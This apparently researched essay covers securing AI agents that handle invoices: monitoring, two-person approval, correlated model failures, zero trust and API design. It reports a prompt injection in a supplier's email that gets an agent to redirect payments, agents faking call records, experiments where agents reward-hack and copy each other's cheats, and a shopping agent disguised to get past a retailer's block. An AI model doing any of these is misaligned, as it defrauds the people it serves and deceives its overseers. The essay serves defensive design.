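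Pistillo and colleagues likewise want testing in conditions that match the agent's actual job, followed by continuous monitoring and further controls in case both fail. They also want each program to decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, so they have an interest in more such tests. The advice is still sensible, because a company that has never decided how many false phone records are too many will find it hard to remove a fast and otherwise useful agent.

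### Why most alarms are false

Another problem with monitoring is that most alarms can be false when few employees are thieves. If 10 of a company's 10,000 employees are stealing from it, a detector that flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff will flag 9 thieves and about 100 honest employees. Only about 1 in 12 alarms is real, even though the detector is right about 99% of honest staff, because there are 999 honest employees for each thief.

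In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee considered a similar case, the screening of 10,000 government laboratory employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test more accurate than a polygraph is likely to be. If the test were set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, it would also flag 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees. If it were set to flag only 39 loyal employees, it would miss 8 of the spies. The committee judged both outcomes unacceptable. It found that the base rate, the share of guilty people in the group, affects the number of false alarms per spy far more than the test's accuracy does.

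False alarms were especially bad in the laboratories because they could harm innocent people's careers and because there was no accurate second test to tell the 8 spies from the 1,598 loyal employees. The National Research Council also worried that false alarms would lower morale and discourage good people from taking the jobs.

Neither problem is as serious for the invoice agent. Suppose a detector with the same error rates checks 10,000 changes of bank details, 10 of them fraudulent. It again raises about 109 alarms, but each concerns a single change rather than somebody's loyalty. The company also has a good way to check each alarm, which is to phone the supplier. At ten minutes a call, 109 calls take about 18 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. The company could even use a more sensitive detector, as long as the extra calls don't tire staff so much that they stop making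 them carefully. The original detector would still miss one fraudulent change in ten, so for suppliers with large invoices the company might do better to phone every time.

### Two approvals for one change

The phone call is a form of separation of duties, because whoever requests a change can't also confirm it. Many organisations use a two-person rule for certain tasks, such as requiring two bank officials to sign a large cheque. Gardner and colleagues say that employees are less likely to attempt fraud if they would need a colleague's help. They describe an executive director who wrote cheques to himself, changed the payees in the accounting system to the names of regular vendors, and filed fake invoices to match. Nobody else had to verify his changes. He was sentenced to more than two years in prison and ordered to repay $400,000.

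The invoice agent's work could be split between one agent that updates supplier records and another that pays invoices, with neither holding the other's permissions. This would stop either agent from inventing a supplier and then paying it, but it would not stop the white-text email. The first agent would replace the supplier's account number in the ledger with the thief's, and the second would pay a genuine invoice to that account, each staying within its own job.

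The company has to divide a change of account number between two principals. The agent can enter the new number as "pending", and the ledger software activates it only when a second principal confirms it with a separate credential. The software has to enforce this division, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is only a policy. Gardner and colleagues warn that employees can easily get around a division of duties that exists only as a policy.

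The second principal could be a clerk or another agent. Small organisations often have too few staff to divide duties, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and a second agent costs much less than a second clerk. How much protection the second agent adds depends on whether the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Say that each checker wrongly approves 1% of fraudulent changes. If the checkers are independent, meaning that a mistake by one says nothing about the other, both are wrong 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. If their mistakes are correlated, the chance that both are wrong is

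p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where p is each checker's failure rate and r is the correlation between their failures. With p at 0.01 and r at 0.5, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.00495, or about 0.5%. That is some fifty times the independent rate.

| Correlation between the checkers | Chance that both approve a fraudulent change | Number approved out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 |
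| 0.5 | 0.5% | about 50 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, eleven times as many fraudulent changes get through as the company would expect from independent checkers. At a correlation of 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first one misses.

Two-person rules for staff also depend on independence, but companies usually have good reason to assume it. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* argues that it is very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies, so a randomly chosen reviewer is probably honest. People do sometimes collude. Gardner and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle department who, with three accomplices, issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driver's licences over five years. But the clerk had to find the accomplices and share the risk with them. Two copies of one model may both misread the same email, or both obey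 it, without any communication between them.

The company can lower the correlation. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other's outputs. This should help with ordinary mistakes, but perhaps less with deliberate attacks, since some injections work against many vendors' models. Giving the checker different information may help more. If the checker never sees the supplier's email, and receives only the old and new account numbers and the bank's own record of who holds the new account, the white text can't reach it directly. The first agent must not be able to attach a note for the checker, or the attacker could use the note to pass the instruction on.

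### What happens when copies fail together

The same problem affects the count of 10 bad actors among 10,000. In that example, the bad actors were few and acted separately. Suppose instead that 10,000 companies each run a copy of the invoice agent, and that each copy has a 0.1% chance each month of paying a fraudulent $4,900 invoice. If the copies fail independently, about ten companies pay in a typical month, losing about $49,000 in total. If they fail only together, then on average nothing happens in 999 months out of 1,000, and in the other month all 10,000 companies pay, losing $49 million in total.

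The average monthly loss is the same in both cases, but the second risk is much harder to learn about from experience. There is about a 95% chance that nothing will go wrong in the first four years, and by then the companies may have relaxed their other checks. Monitoring also becomes less predictable. A detector that catches 90% of varied attacks may catch either all or none of 10,000 identical ones, because it may classify each one the same way.

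Real agents fall between these extremes, because copies of a model have different instructions and read different emails. Similarity also has advantages. When one copy fails, the vendor learns about a fault that the others probably share and can correct it in all of them. The 3,000 trials are also evidence about every copy only because the copies are alike, so a company can't rely on that evidence and also assume that two copies will fail independently.

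### How cheating spreads between agents

Copies can also influence each other if they read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid repeated the main comparisons on other models.

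Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. Agents were not allowed to write code to fit particular tests, and an agent that could not complete the task had to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test's input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect, because a problem that led one agent to cheat could easily have led its teammates to cheat anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted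 cheats the file contained. Adding one accepted cheat to a file with none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

The 44% for team agents with an empty file is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, even though those team agents had seen no accepted cheat. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated without it. A company might write something similar without thinking, such as "the ledger accepts a change once the phone-call field is filled in". It would be worth testing whether such wording leads an invoice agent to fill in the field without making a call.

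Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, a second agent reviewed each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the shared file, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

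The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, yet it caught almost every cheat. So two copies of a model don't always fail together, at least when one has the job of checking the other. But nobody was trying to deceive this reviewer, whereas a criminal who knew about the invoice company's second agent would write an email to fool both.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. One agent in each network was told to cheat every time. Where honest agents stayed silent, the cheating rate among the others rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some may have cheated because they had seen the same failures as their neighbours, rather than because they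 copied them. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty file.

The habit did not always last. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they moved to a new problem in the same conversation with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. These results suggest that restarting an agent between jobs, which takes little effort, may remove much of the effect.

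Insider programs also rely on colleagues to report suspicious behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the file contained an unmarked cheat, compared with 82% when the same cheat was marked as accepted. Agents outside the laboratory may not give such warnings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from one another through a message board, and finds no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop this. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may not be typical.

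Behavior varied considerably between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other tasks or for other models from the same developer. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The percentages would probably be lower for invoices, because an invoice agent can usually finish its job honestly. In these experiments, every honest program failed a test, and a teammate's cheat showed the agent a method that worked. The invented phone call is the closest match, since acting honestly might have meant missing the deadline. If the ledger accepts that false record and other agents consult past entries to learn how to handle a bounced payment, they may learn to invent calls too. Vaid suggests marking work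 as accepted only after it passes checks that the agents can't see. For the invoice agents, one such check could use the phone company's record of outgoing calls.

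## Zero trust: deciding on every request

An agent with insider access keeps its permissions from day to day while the company watches for misuse. Under zero trust, the company still writes rules in advance about what the agent may do, but software checks those rules each time the agent tries to use a system, and any permission it grants soon expires.

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each access request, on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised. Companies traditionally concentrated on their perimeter. Anyone who had logged in behind the firewall could reach a broad range of systems, so an attacker who got that far could move between machines with little to stop them.

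According to Rose and colleagues, a group called the Jericho Forum argued in 2004 that a computer shouldn't be trusted just because of its place on a network, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the name "zero trust". Google built the best-known early version, BeyondCorp, in the years after hackers broke into its network in 2009. Many companies let remote staff in through a VPN, an encrypted link that puts a distant laptop on the office network. With BeyondCorp, Google's staff could work from any network without a VPN, because a gateway in front of the company's applications ran the same checks on the person and the laptop whether they were in the office or elsewhere.

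### What the "zero" refers to

A system that trusted no one would have to refuse every request, because no check can prove that a requester is safe. The name "zero trust" and some slogans nevertheless suggest such a system. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), for example, sums up the approach as "trust nothing, verify everything".

Rose and colleagues rule out only implicit trust, such as trusting a computer because it is in the office or because the company owns it. A zero-trust system trusts people and programs only after checking them, and only for a particular use. Their example of implicit trust is an airport, where passengers who have passed the security checkpoint mix freely in the boarding area and are all treated as trusted. Rose and colleagues want such areas to be as small as possible, which means moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protection. Searching passengers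 at the door of each aircraft would make the trusted area much smaller, but it would also make the queues much longer.

Even with zero trust, a company still has to trust the software that makes the decisions and the records it consults, which for the invoice agent include the ledger. An administrator who can edit the software's rules could make an unapproved change or accidentally shut down normal business.

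### One payment request, step by step

Suppose the agent has a $4,200 invoice to pay, and the company has put a zero-trust gateway in front of its payment software. In the design that Rose and colleagues describe, the request goes through these steps:

1. The agent's harness sends the payment request. The gateway, known as the policy enforcement point, holds it before it reaches the payment software.
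2. The gateway passes the details to the policy engine, the program that makes the decision. The engine compares them with the company's rules and with its information about the agent, the computer, the payment software and recent events.
3. The engine approves or refuses the request and logs the decision.
4. After an approval, a component called the policy administrator issues a credential and tells the gateway to open a connection. The company might make this credential valid for one payment and for sixty seconds.
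5. The gateway lets the payment through and closes the connection. The agent has to make a new request to pay the next invoice.

The engine's findings might look like this:

| What the engine checks | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Identity | The request carries the invoice agent's own valid credential |
| Device | The agent's server has the latest security updates and runs only approved software |
| Resource | The payment software accepts payments from this agent of up to $5,000, to accounts listed in the ledger |
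| Context | It is Tuesday morning, the agent has made a normal number of payments, and there are no reports of an attack under way |

All four checks pass, as they should for a genuine invoice. But suppose that on Monday the agent obeyed the white text in the supplier's email and put a thief's account number in the ledger. When the supplier's next genuine invoice arrives on Tuesday, all four checks pass again because the thief's account is now listed in the ledger. The engine also approved Monday's change, since the company allows the agent to update bank details. It made a fresh decision each time, but without considering why the agent was acting.

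Rose and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that an attacker with valid credentials may still be able to reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. They also warn that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker is not allowed to perform. Their 2020 warning was about automated tools for managing network security, but it describes the white-text email well.

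Zero trust works much better against a thief who copies the agent's token from a log file, because the token has probably expired by the time the thief tries it, and the request comes from an unknown computer. It also helps if the white text contains an instruction to open the payroll system, because no rule allows the agent to do this and the engine will refuse every request.

How much else the engine catches depends partly on whether it considers the requester's recent history. Rose and colleagues call an engine that does so "contextual" and one that evaluates each request alone "singular". Their example is a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. A contextual engine can raise an alert when the number passes 100, while a singular one may approve every request. For the invoice company, a contextual engine could stop a run of twenty $4,900 payments, each under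 the limit. But the payment history would give it no reason to stop a single payment of the usual amount to a regular supplier.

### From sessions to single actions

NIST defines zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but its detailed principles are looser. A requester gets access for a session, and the check on that requester may have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately before. This is a reasonable compromise for an employee who spends an hour in a database, since entering a password before every search would be very frustrating. But an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and it could read a hostile email halfway through. A check at the start of the session would be too early to detect any manipulation by that email.

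The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, issued by six agencies, therefore asks for a fresh cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before every call that needs special privileges, as well as a central decision on each request. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and any extra rights for part of a job should end with that part. In one example, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that the system granted at startup and never checked again. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses, gains access to sensitive account functions through it, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request could have kept the attacker out of the account functions, and better separation between the agents could have stopped the attack from spreading.

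The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This would detect an attacker's tampering with the harness but not a prompt injection, which changes the prompt and leaves the code unchanged.

Anthropic's guide, published in May 2026, calls for permissions that cover a single task, cryptographic identities and protection for the agent's stored memory. It groups its controls into three tiers so that a company can match them to its experience and risk tolerance. Anthropic also says that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold.

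The guide's main answer to that problem is "least agency", an idea the security non-profit OWASP has promoted. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to OWASP's group on agents, gives the example of an agent that can read a customer database and send emails. Both permissions are appropriate for the agent's job, but after a prompt injection the agent could email customer records to a stranger. Least privilege limits what the agent can reach, while least agency also limits how much it can decide for itself. For example, a designer might replace open access to the database with a few fixed queries. According to Resilient Cyber, the guide recommends that software outside the model enforce the most important limits, with prompt instructions such as "always ask before deleting files" serving only as a backup.

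Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* describes least agency as a logical progression of methods that companies already use to control their system administrators' accounts. That seems fair, and it may be reassuring that companies have some experience with such controls. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* highlights a less familiar requirement, that controls no longer qualify if they only add friction. A delay that would discourage a human attacker may achieve very little against a program that can make a thousand attempts as easily as one.

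This standard suits controls meant to keep an attacker out, but the company shouldn't apply it to every control. A daily cap on the agent's total payments would reduce a $98,000 loss and give someone time to notice, even though it wouldn't make theft impossible.

### Whether narrow and brief access contains the harm

The argument for zero trust runs as follows:

1. An attacker may already control some account, device or agent in the company.
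2. Each permission covers only what the current task needs.
3. Each permission expires soon after the agent receives it.
4. An attacker who gains control can therefore do only limited harm.

Assuming a breach makes sense for an agent that reads strangers' emails all day. But Rose and colleagues had mainly intruders in mind, and many of their checks look for signs of one, such as an unpatched laptop or a login from an unfamiliar place. A manipulated agent shows no such signs, because it runs on a healthy server and uses its own credential. The only thing wrong is text in its prompt, which the policy engine in their design never receives.

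Short-lived permissions stop a thief who has copied a token, but they do little to restrain a manipulated agent, which can request a new permission when the old one expires. Even a permission that lasts sixty seconds gives an agent more than enough time to make a payment.

Narrow permissions would limit what a manipulated agent can do, but few companies have put them in place. Resilient Cyber, whose author worked on zero trust in the US government, reports that most organisations are still at an early stage of zero trust even for human users. Old systems, tight budgets and internal politics hold them back. Strict rules can also backfire. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that refusing requests for agents leads employees to adopt them anyway, out of the security team's sight. If a company narrows its official agent's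 access too far, a clerk may start using a private agent that has the clerk's full access.

Even narrow, brief permissions might not keep the harm small. Monday's change affected one field in one record and took perhaps a second. The permission to edit the record expired within a minute, but the new account number stayed in the ledger. If the supplier sends a $4,200 invoice every week and nobody notices for four weeks, the thief receives $16,800. Zero trust limits which systems a compromised agent can reach and what it can do there, but the harm stays small only if none of the permitted actions can do much damage.

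### Permissions for work that nobody can predict

The hardest objection to zero trust comes from NIST itself. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to agents whose actions nobody can fully predict. A policy engine has the same problem, because it can only apply rules that somebody has already written.

Suppose an invoice may call for one of five unusual actions, such as resending a bounced payment, splitting a payment in two or updating a supplier's bank details. Each action is needed for 1% of invoices, and no invoice needs more than one. If the company grants the agent all five permissions in advance, then for 95% of invoices the agent holds five powerful permissions it doesn't need, and an attacker can exploit any of them through a hostile email. If the company grants none, the agent gets stuck on 5% of invoices.

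Deciding on each request would let the engine limit an unusual permission to the invoices that call for it, but only if the engine could determine which invoices those are. Often the only evidence is the agent's own request, which the agent may be making because of the white text.

Booth and colleagues also point out that an agent's situation can change after the rules are written. An agent may gain new tools, or combine data from several sources into something more sensitive than any single source. They ask whether policies can adjust as this happens, and how to tell whether a user is entitled to see the combined result. For instance, a clerk might be allowed to see each supplier's prices but not a table ranking suppliers by how much they overcharge.

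*SoK*, a December survey of research on agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), describes the general problem as a mismatch between trust and authorization. An agent's permissions stay fixed, while its trustworthiness rises and falls with what it has just read. In its example, an agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links, and the authorization check allows both.

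The mismatch can cause trouble even without an attacker. Shi and colleagues recount reports from December 2025 about the Doubao AI phone, whose built-in agent could tap the screen for its owner. When owners asked it to grab tickets or items in flash sales, it tapped far faster than a person could. Services such as WeChat and Alipay took it for a bot and froze many users' accounts. The phone's permission system allowed the agent to tap but did not limit how fast.

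To close the gap, Shi and colleagues propose allowing an action only if trust exceeds risk by a set margin:

(T_B × T_I) ÷ R ≥ θ

T_B is a score for how far to trust the information the agent is acting on, and T_I is a score for its plan, including the tools it intends to use. R is the risk of the action, taken as the highest of three scores: how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread. θ is the margin, though they suggest using two in practice. The system allows actions above the higher margin, refuses those below the lower one and asks a person about anything in between.

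Suppose a clerk types an instruction for an agent to change a supplier's bank details. The company might score both the information and the plan at 0.9 and the risk at 0.6, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.35. This is above the required margin of 1.2, so the change goes ahead. If the same instruction comes from an email, the score for the information might fall to 0.4. The result is then 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 0.6, and the system refuses. The agent, its permission and the action are identical in the two cases, so an ordinary authorization check would give the same result in both.

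The formula identifies the factors a better check would have to consider, but it doesn't provide their values. The scores in this example are made up, and a company would struggle to find real ones. In the phone case, Shi and colleagues give the agent's plan a low score because the taps came less than a tenth of a second apart. The total is 0.2, well below their margin of 1.2, so the system would have blocked the taps. But a designer who already knew that fast tapping was a problem could have set a speed limit without calculating a score. A failure that nobody has anticipated is a harder test, and a fraudulent email that looks trustworthy would get a good score.

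Shi and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that fixed permissions fail. They imagine an agent that runs another program and deletes everything if that program finishes. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish (the halting problem is undecidable), so no general method can tell in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt a forbidden action.

The proof holds, but it matters less for security than they suggest. A company doesn't need to predict that an agent will try to delete everything if the system will refuse the attempt. Least privilege has always worked this way, for people as well as programs. But fixed permissions can't separate good and bad uses of an action the agent is allowed to take, which the email example shows better than the proof does.

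### Purpose, context and reversibility

One way to address the least-privilege problem is to tie each permission to a stated purpose. For example, the agent would receive permission to pay one named supplier $4,200 for invoice 4417, rather than a general right to pay suppliers, and would lose that permission after paying. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends a related measure, monitoring agents for differences between what they say they intend to do and what they do.

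How much this helps depends on who states the purpose. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but a manipulated agent can give a false reason or sincerely repeat one the attacker supplied. The company is safer if the purpose comes from a source the agent can't alter. If a manager has approved an order for $4,200 of paper, ordinary software can match the invoice to that order and create the permission without relying on the agent's account. This would stop the agent from paying an invented supplier or an inflated amount.

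It would not stop the redirected payment, because an order for paper doesn't normally include the supplier's account number. The change of bank details is harder still, because no manager approves a supplier's switch of banks in advance. The company first hears of it from a message, which may be the attack. Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, a critique of the guide, argues that someone still has to decide whether a given agent may take a given action, for a given task and set of data. Tying permissions to a purpose does little to make that decision easier unless a reliable record of the task exists.

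Another reply is to give the policy engine more context. For example, it could hold any payment to an account number that has changed in the past month. That rule would catch Tuesday's payment, even though every check in the table passed. The rule relies on specialists' knowledge that, in invoice fraud, a payment often follows soon after a change of account. To apply it, the engine only has to look up when the account number changed, without estimating whether the agent is trustworthy.

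Writing a rule like this requires knowing about a particular fraud, and the rule also catches honest suppliers who really have changed banks. Rose and colleagues expect a period of tuning after a company introduces zero trust, during which the system refuses some legitimate requests. General measures of unusual behaviour will probably need more tuning for agents than for staff, because an agent may do the same job differently each time. An attacker can also stay within the normal pattern. Anthropic warns that monitoring has to account for attacks that succeed through persistence, and a thief who redirects one modest invoice a month may never stand out. Engines could also consider where an agent's information came from, which is the reason for the email's low score.

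The company can also accept that some decisions will be wrong and make them easier to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency gains until security practices mature. Under Shi and colleagues' formula, an action that is hard to undo is high risk even if it exposes no sensitive data.

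Monday's change is easy to undo if the ledger keeps the old account number, but Tuesday's payment is much harder to recover once the thief has withdrawn the money. The company could therefore delay the first payment to any new account. This would give someone else time to find the mistake, though it wouldn't help the engine judge the agent's purpose. In the original example, the supplier phoned a week later to ask about its money, so a ten-day delay would have kept the money in the company's account, but a two-day delay would have ended too soon. A supplier with a genuine new account would also wait ten days for the first payment, and might reasonably complain.

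Some mistakes cannot be undone. If the agent emails one supplier's bank details to another, the company cannot make the recipient forget them, so it has to block the email before it is sent.

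## The agent as an outside client

The zero-trust gateway approved Monday's change of bank details because the ledger software offered that operation and the company's rules let the agent use it. Under the outside-client model, the company would remove that operation. The agent could make only a few kinds of request, and the same limits would apply no matter how good its reasons sounded.

A company can treat its own agent as an outside client by making it call internal systems the way external software would. Other agents do come from outside the company, such as a customer's shopping agent on a retailer's website.

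### How a public API protects itself

Suppose the company also runs a public API through which suppliers' programs can check whether it has paid their invoices. Anyone on the internet can send requests to this API, so its designers start by offering very few operations. A supplier's program can look up the status of one invoice, but it can't search the ledger because the API has no operation for that.

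Each supplier's program has its own key. One program requests invoice 4417, which its supplier sent, and receives it. It then requests invoice 4418, which came from a competitor. If the server checks only that the key is valid and that suppliers may use this operation, it will return the competitor's invoice. On every request that names a record, the server also has to check that the record belongs to the caller, which is called object-level authorization.

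A missing or faulty check of this kind comes first in OWASP's API Security Top 10, a widely used list of weaknesses in APIs. The 2023 edition has these entries:

| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Broken object level authorization | A caller reaches a record that belongs to someone else |
| 2. Broken authentication | An attacker passes as another caller |
| 3. Broken object property level authorization | A caller may use a record, but also sees or edits a field in it that should be off limits |
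| 4. Unrestricted resource consumption | A caller can run up any amount of work or cost |
| 5. Broken function level authorization | An ordinary caller can use an administrator's operation |
| 6. Unrestricted access to sensitive business flows | Automated use of a legitimate operation harms the business |
| 7. Server side request forgery | A caller gets the server to fetch something from a place the caller can't reach |
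| 8. Security misconfiguration | Settings are unsafe or updates are missing |
| 9. Improper inventory management | Old or forgotten versions of the API keep running |
| 10. Unsafe consumption of APIs | The server trusts data from another company's API without checking it |

The order of the list reflects specialists' judgement. OWASP asked the public for data but did not get enough for a meaningful statistical analysis, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how common each weakness is.

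Several entries matter for a company that pays invoices. The third is a risk to bank details because a program allowed to correct a supplier's phone number could also change the account number in the same record unless the server checks each field. The seventh is a confused deputy problem, in which a caller tricks the server into misusing its own access.

Input validation is a more basic protection. The server rejects any request that doesn't have the expected form, such as a payment of minus $4,200, but this check doesn't detect dishonest requests that are well formed. Rate limits restrict how many requests a caller can make in a given time, and spending caps restrict how much those requests can cost.

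Retries also need care. Suppose a program requests a payment of $4,200 and the connection drops before it receives a response. The payment may have gone through, so if the program sends the request again, the supplier may get $8,400. Payment APIs often prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to the request. The server stores the label, and if it receives the same one again, it returns the first result without making a second payment.

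The sixth entry is harder to defend against, because every request is legitimate. OWASP gives the example of a person who books 90% of the seats on a flight that has no cancellation fee, then cancels them all shortly before departure so that the airline has to cut its prices. Each booking passes object-level authorization and input validation. OWASP's suggested defences would also stop an honest customer's shopping agent, because they include tests that only a human should pass and checks for inhuman speed, such as filling a cart and paying within a second.

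### Treating the company's own agent as a stranger

The company could put a small API of this kind between its invoice agent and everything else. The agent can do three things: read an invoice from the day's queue, request payment of that invoice to a payee already on file, or refer the invoice to a clerk. When it requests a payment of $4,200, the server goes through these steps:

1. It authenticates the agent.
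2. It confirms that the invoice exists, that nobody has paid it, and that it belongs to the supplier named in the request.
3. It confirms that the amount matches the invoice and is no more than $5,000.
4. It adds the amount to the day's total and refuses if the result would exceed $20,000.
5. It looks up the supplier's account number in the ledger and pays.
6. It records the payment under the invoice number, so a repeated request returns the original result.

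The request has no field for an account number. Even if the white text in the supplier's email convinces the agent, the agent has no operation that would carry out the instruction. The most it can do is refer the invoice to a clerk with a note about new bank details, and the clerk should then phone the supplier.

This prevents a whole type of fraud through the agent, but a dishonest supplier already on file can still bill for paper that never arrived. Attackers also have more reason to target the ledger's list of payees, and a thief who can't get the agent to edit it may write instead to a clerk who has permission to edit it.

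Object-level authorization helps less with the invoice agent than with suppliers' programs. Each supplier owns a few invoices, so the server can check whether the caller owns the invoice it requests. The invoice agent works for the whole company and may need any supplier's invoice, so a check on the agent's identity alone would pass every time. The company can narrow the agent's access by having ordinary software open one invoice to it at a time. While the agent is working on invoice 4417, the server refuses its requests for any other invoice.

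*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) measured how much protection rules of this kind add. They simulated a group of organisations whose agents handle student records, and attacked the agents in 14 ways. In one attack, an agent at one organisation asked another organisation's agent to mark a student as graduated. The system stopped this 16% of the time when it checked only identity and the agents' configuration, and 71% of the time when software also refused any record change that began with an outside request. A rule against processing the same transaction twice raised the share of repeated transactions stopped from 15% to 75%. Six kinds of ordinary task succeeded about as often with all the defences on (92%) as with none (91%).

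The rule against repeats missed some cases because it relied on a transaction number that some models left out of their requests. A stricter server would have rejected any request without one. The invoice API avoids the problem by using the invoice number, which the agent can't omit or replace with a fresh label. The models in this experiment, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current agent would attempt these actions. But a rule in the server's code would block the same forbidden request from a newer model.

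### What a daily cap guarantees

Under a cap of $20,000 a day, a run of $4,900 payments would stop after the fourth, at $19,600. Whatever caused the payments, the most the company can lose is

daily cap × number of days before discovery.

If the company compares its payments with its deliveries every evening, it can lose $20,000. If nobody checks until a supplier complains a week later, it can lose $140,000. The cap doesn't speed up discovery. Halving the time before someone checks reduces the possible loss as much as halving the cap, without delaying legitimate payments.

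The guarantee holds only if the server applies the cap properly. The server should keep one total for the company's account, because ten agents with a cap each could together spend $200,000. It also has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise it may check two simultaneous $4,000 requests against the same total of $16,000 and approve both, bringing the total to $24,000. The cap should cover a rolling 24-hour window, because if the total resets at midnight, a thief can take $20,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $20,000 two minutes later.

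The cap also limits legitimate payments. A company that pays $12,000 on most days may owe $60,000 at the end of the month, and a clerk would have to approve anything above the cap. An attacker who can't steal anything could still use up the allowance by paying real invoices that aren't due yet, leaving urgent ones unpaid. That would be a nuisance, but someone would probably notice quickly.

### When the agent belongs to a customer

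A retailer can't redesign a customer's agent or read its prompts. The best-known dispute about such agents is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy things on Amazon through the user's account. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity said the Assistant relies on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers.

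Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents could not use its store. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

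Much of the argument was about the user-agent string, a line of text that every browser sends to websites to identify itself. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself in this string, and accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity declined to use an identifying string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that such a string would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

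Amazon says that applications that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Search Engine Journal's summary. In a blog post quoted by CX Dive, Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor". Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Perplexity also suggested Amazon had a commercial motive, because it would rather show shoppers advertisements than let an agent pick the best product.

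Neither comparison settles much. A person who sends an assistant to a shop doesn't expect the assistant to announce at the door that they are shopping for someone else, but the shop can still turn the assistant away. A human assistant also can't visit on behalf of a million customers at once. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, sided with Amazon in a brief to the appeals court, arguing that a bot that gets in by misidentifying itself has no authorization.

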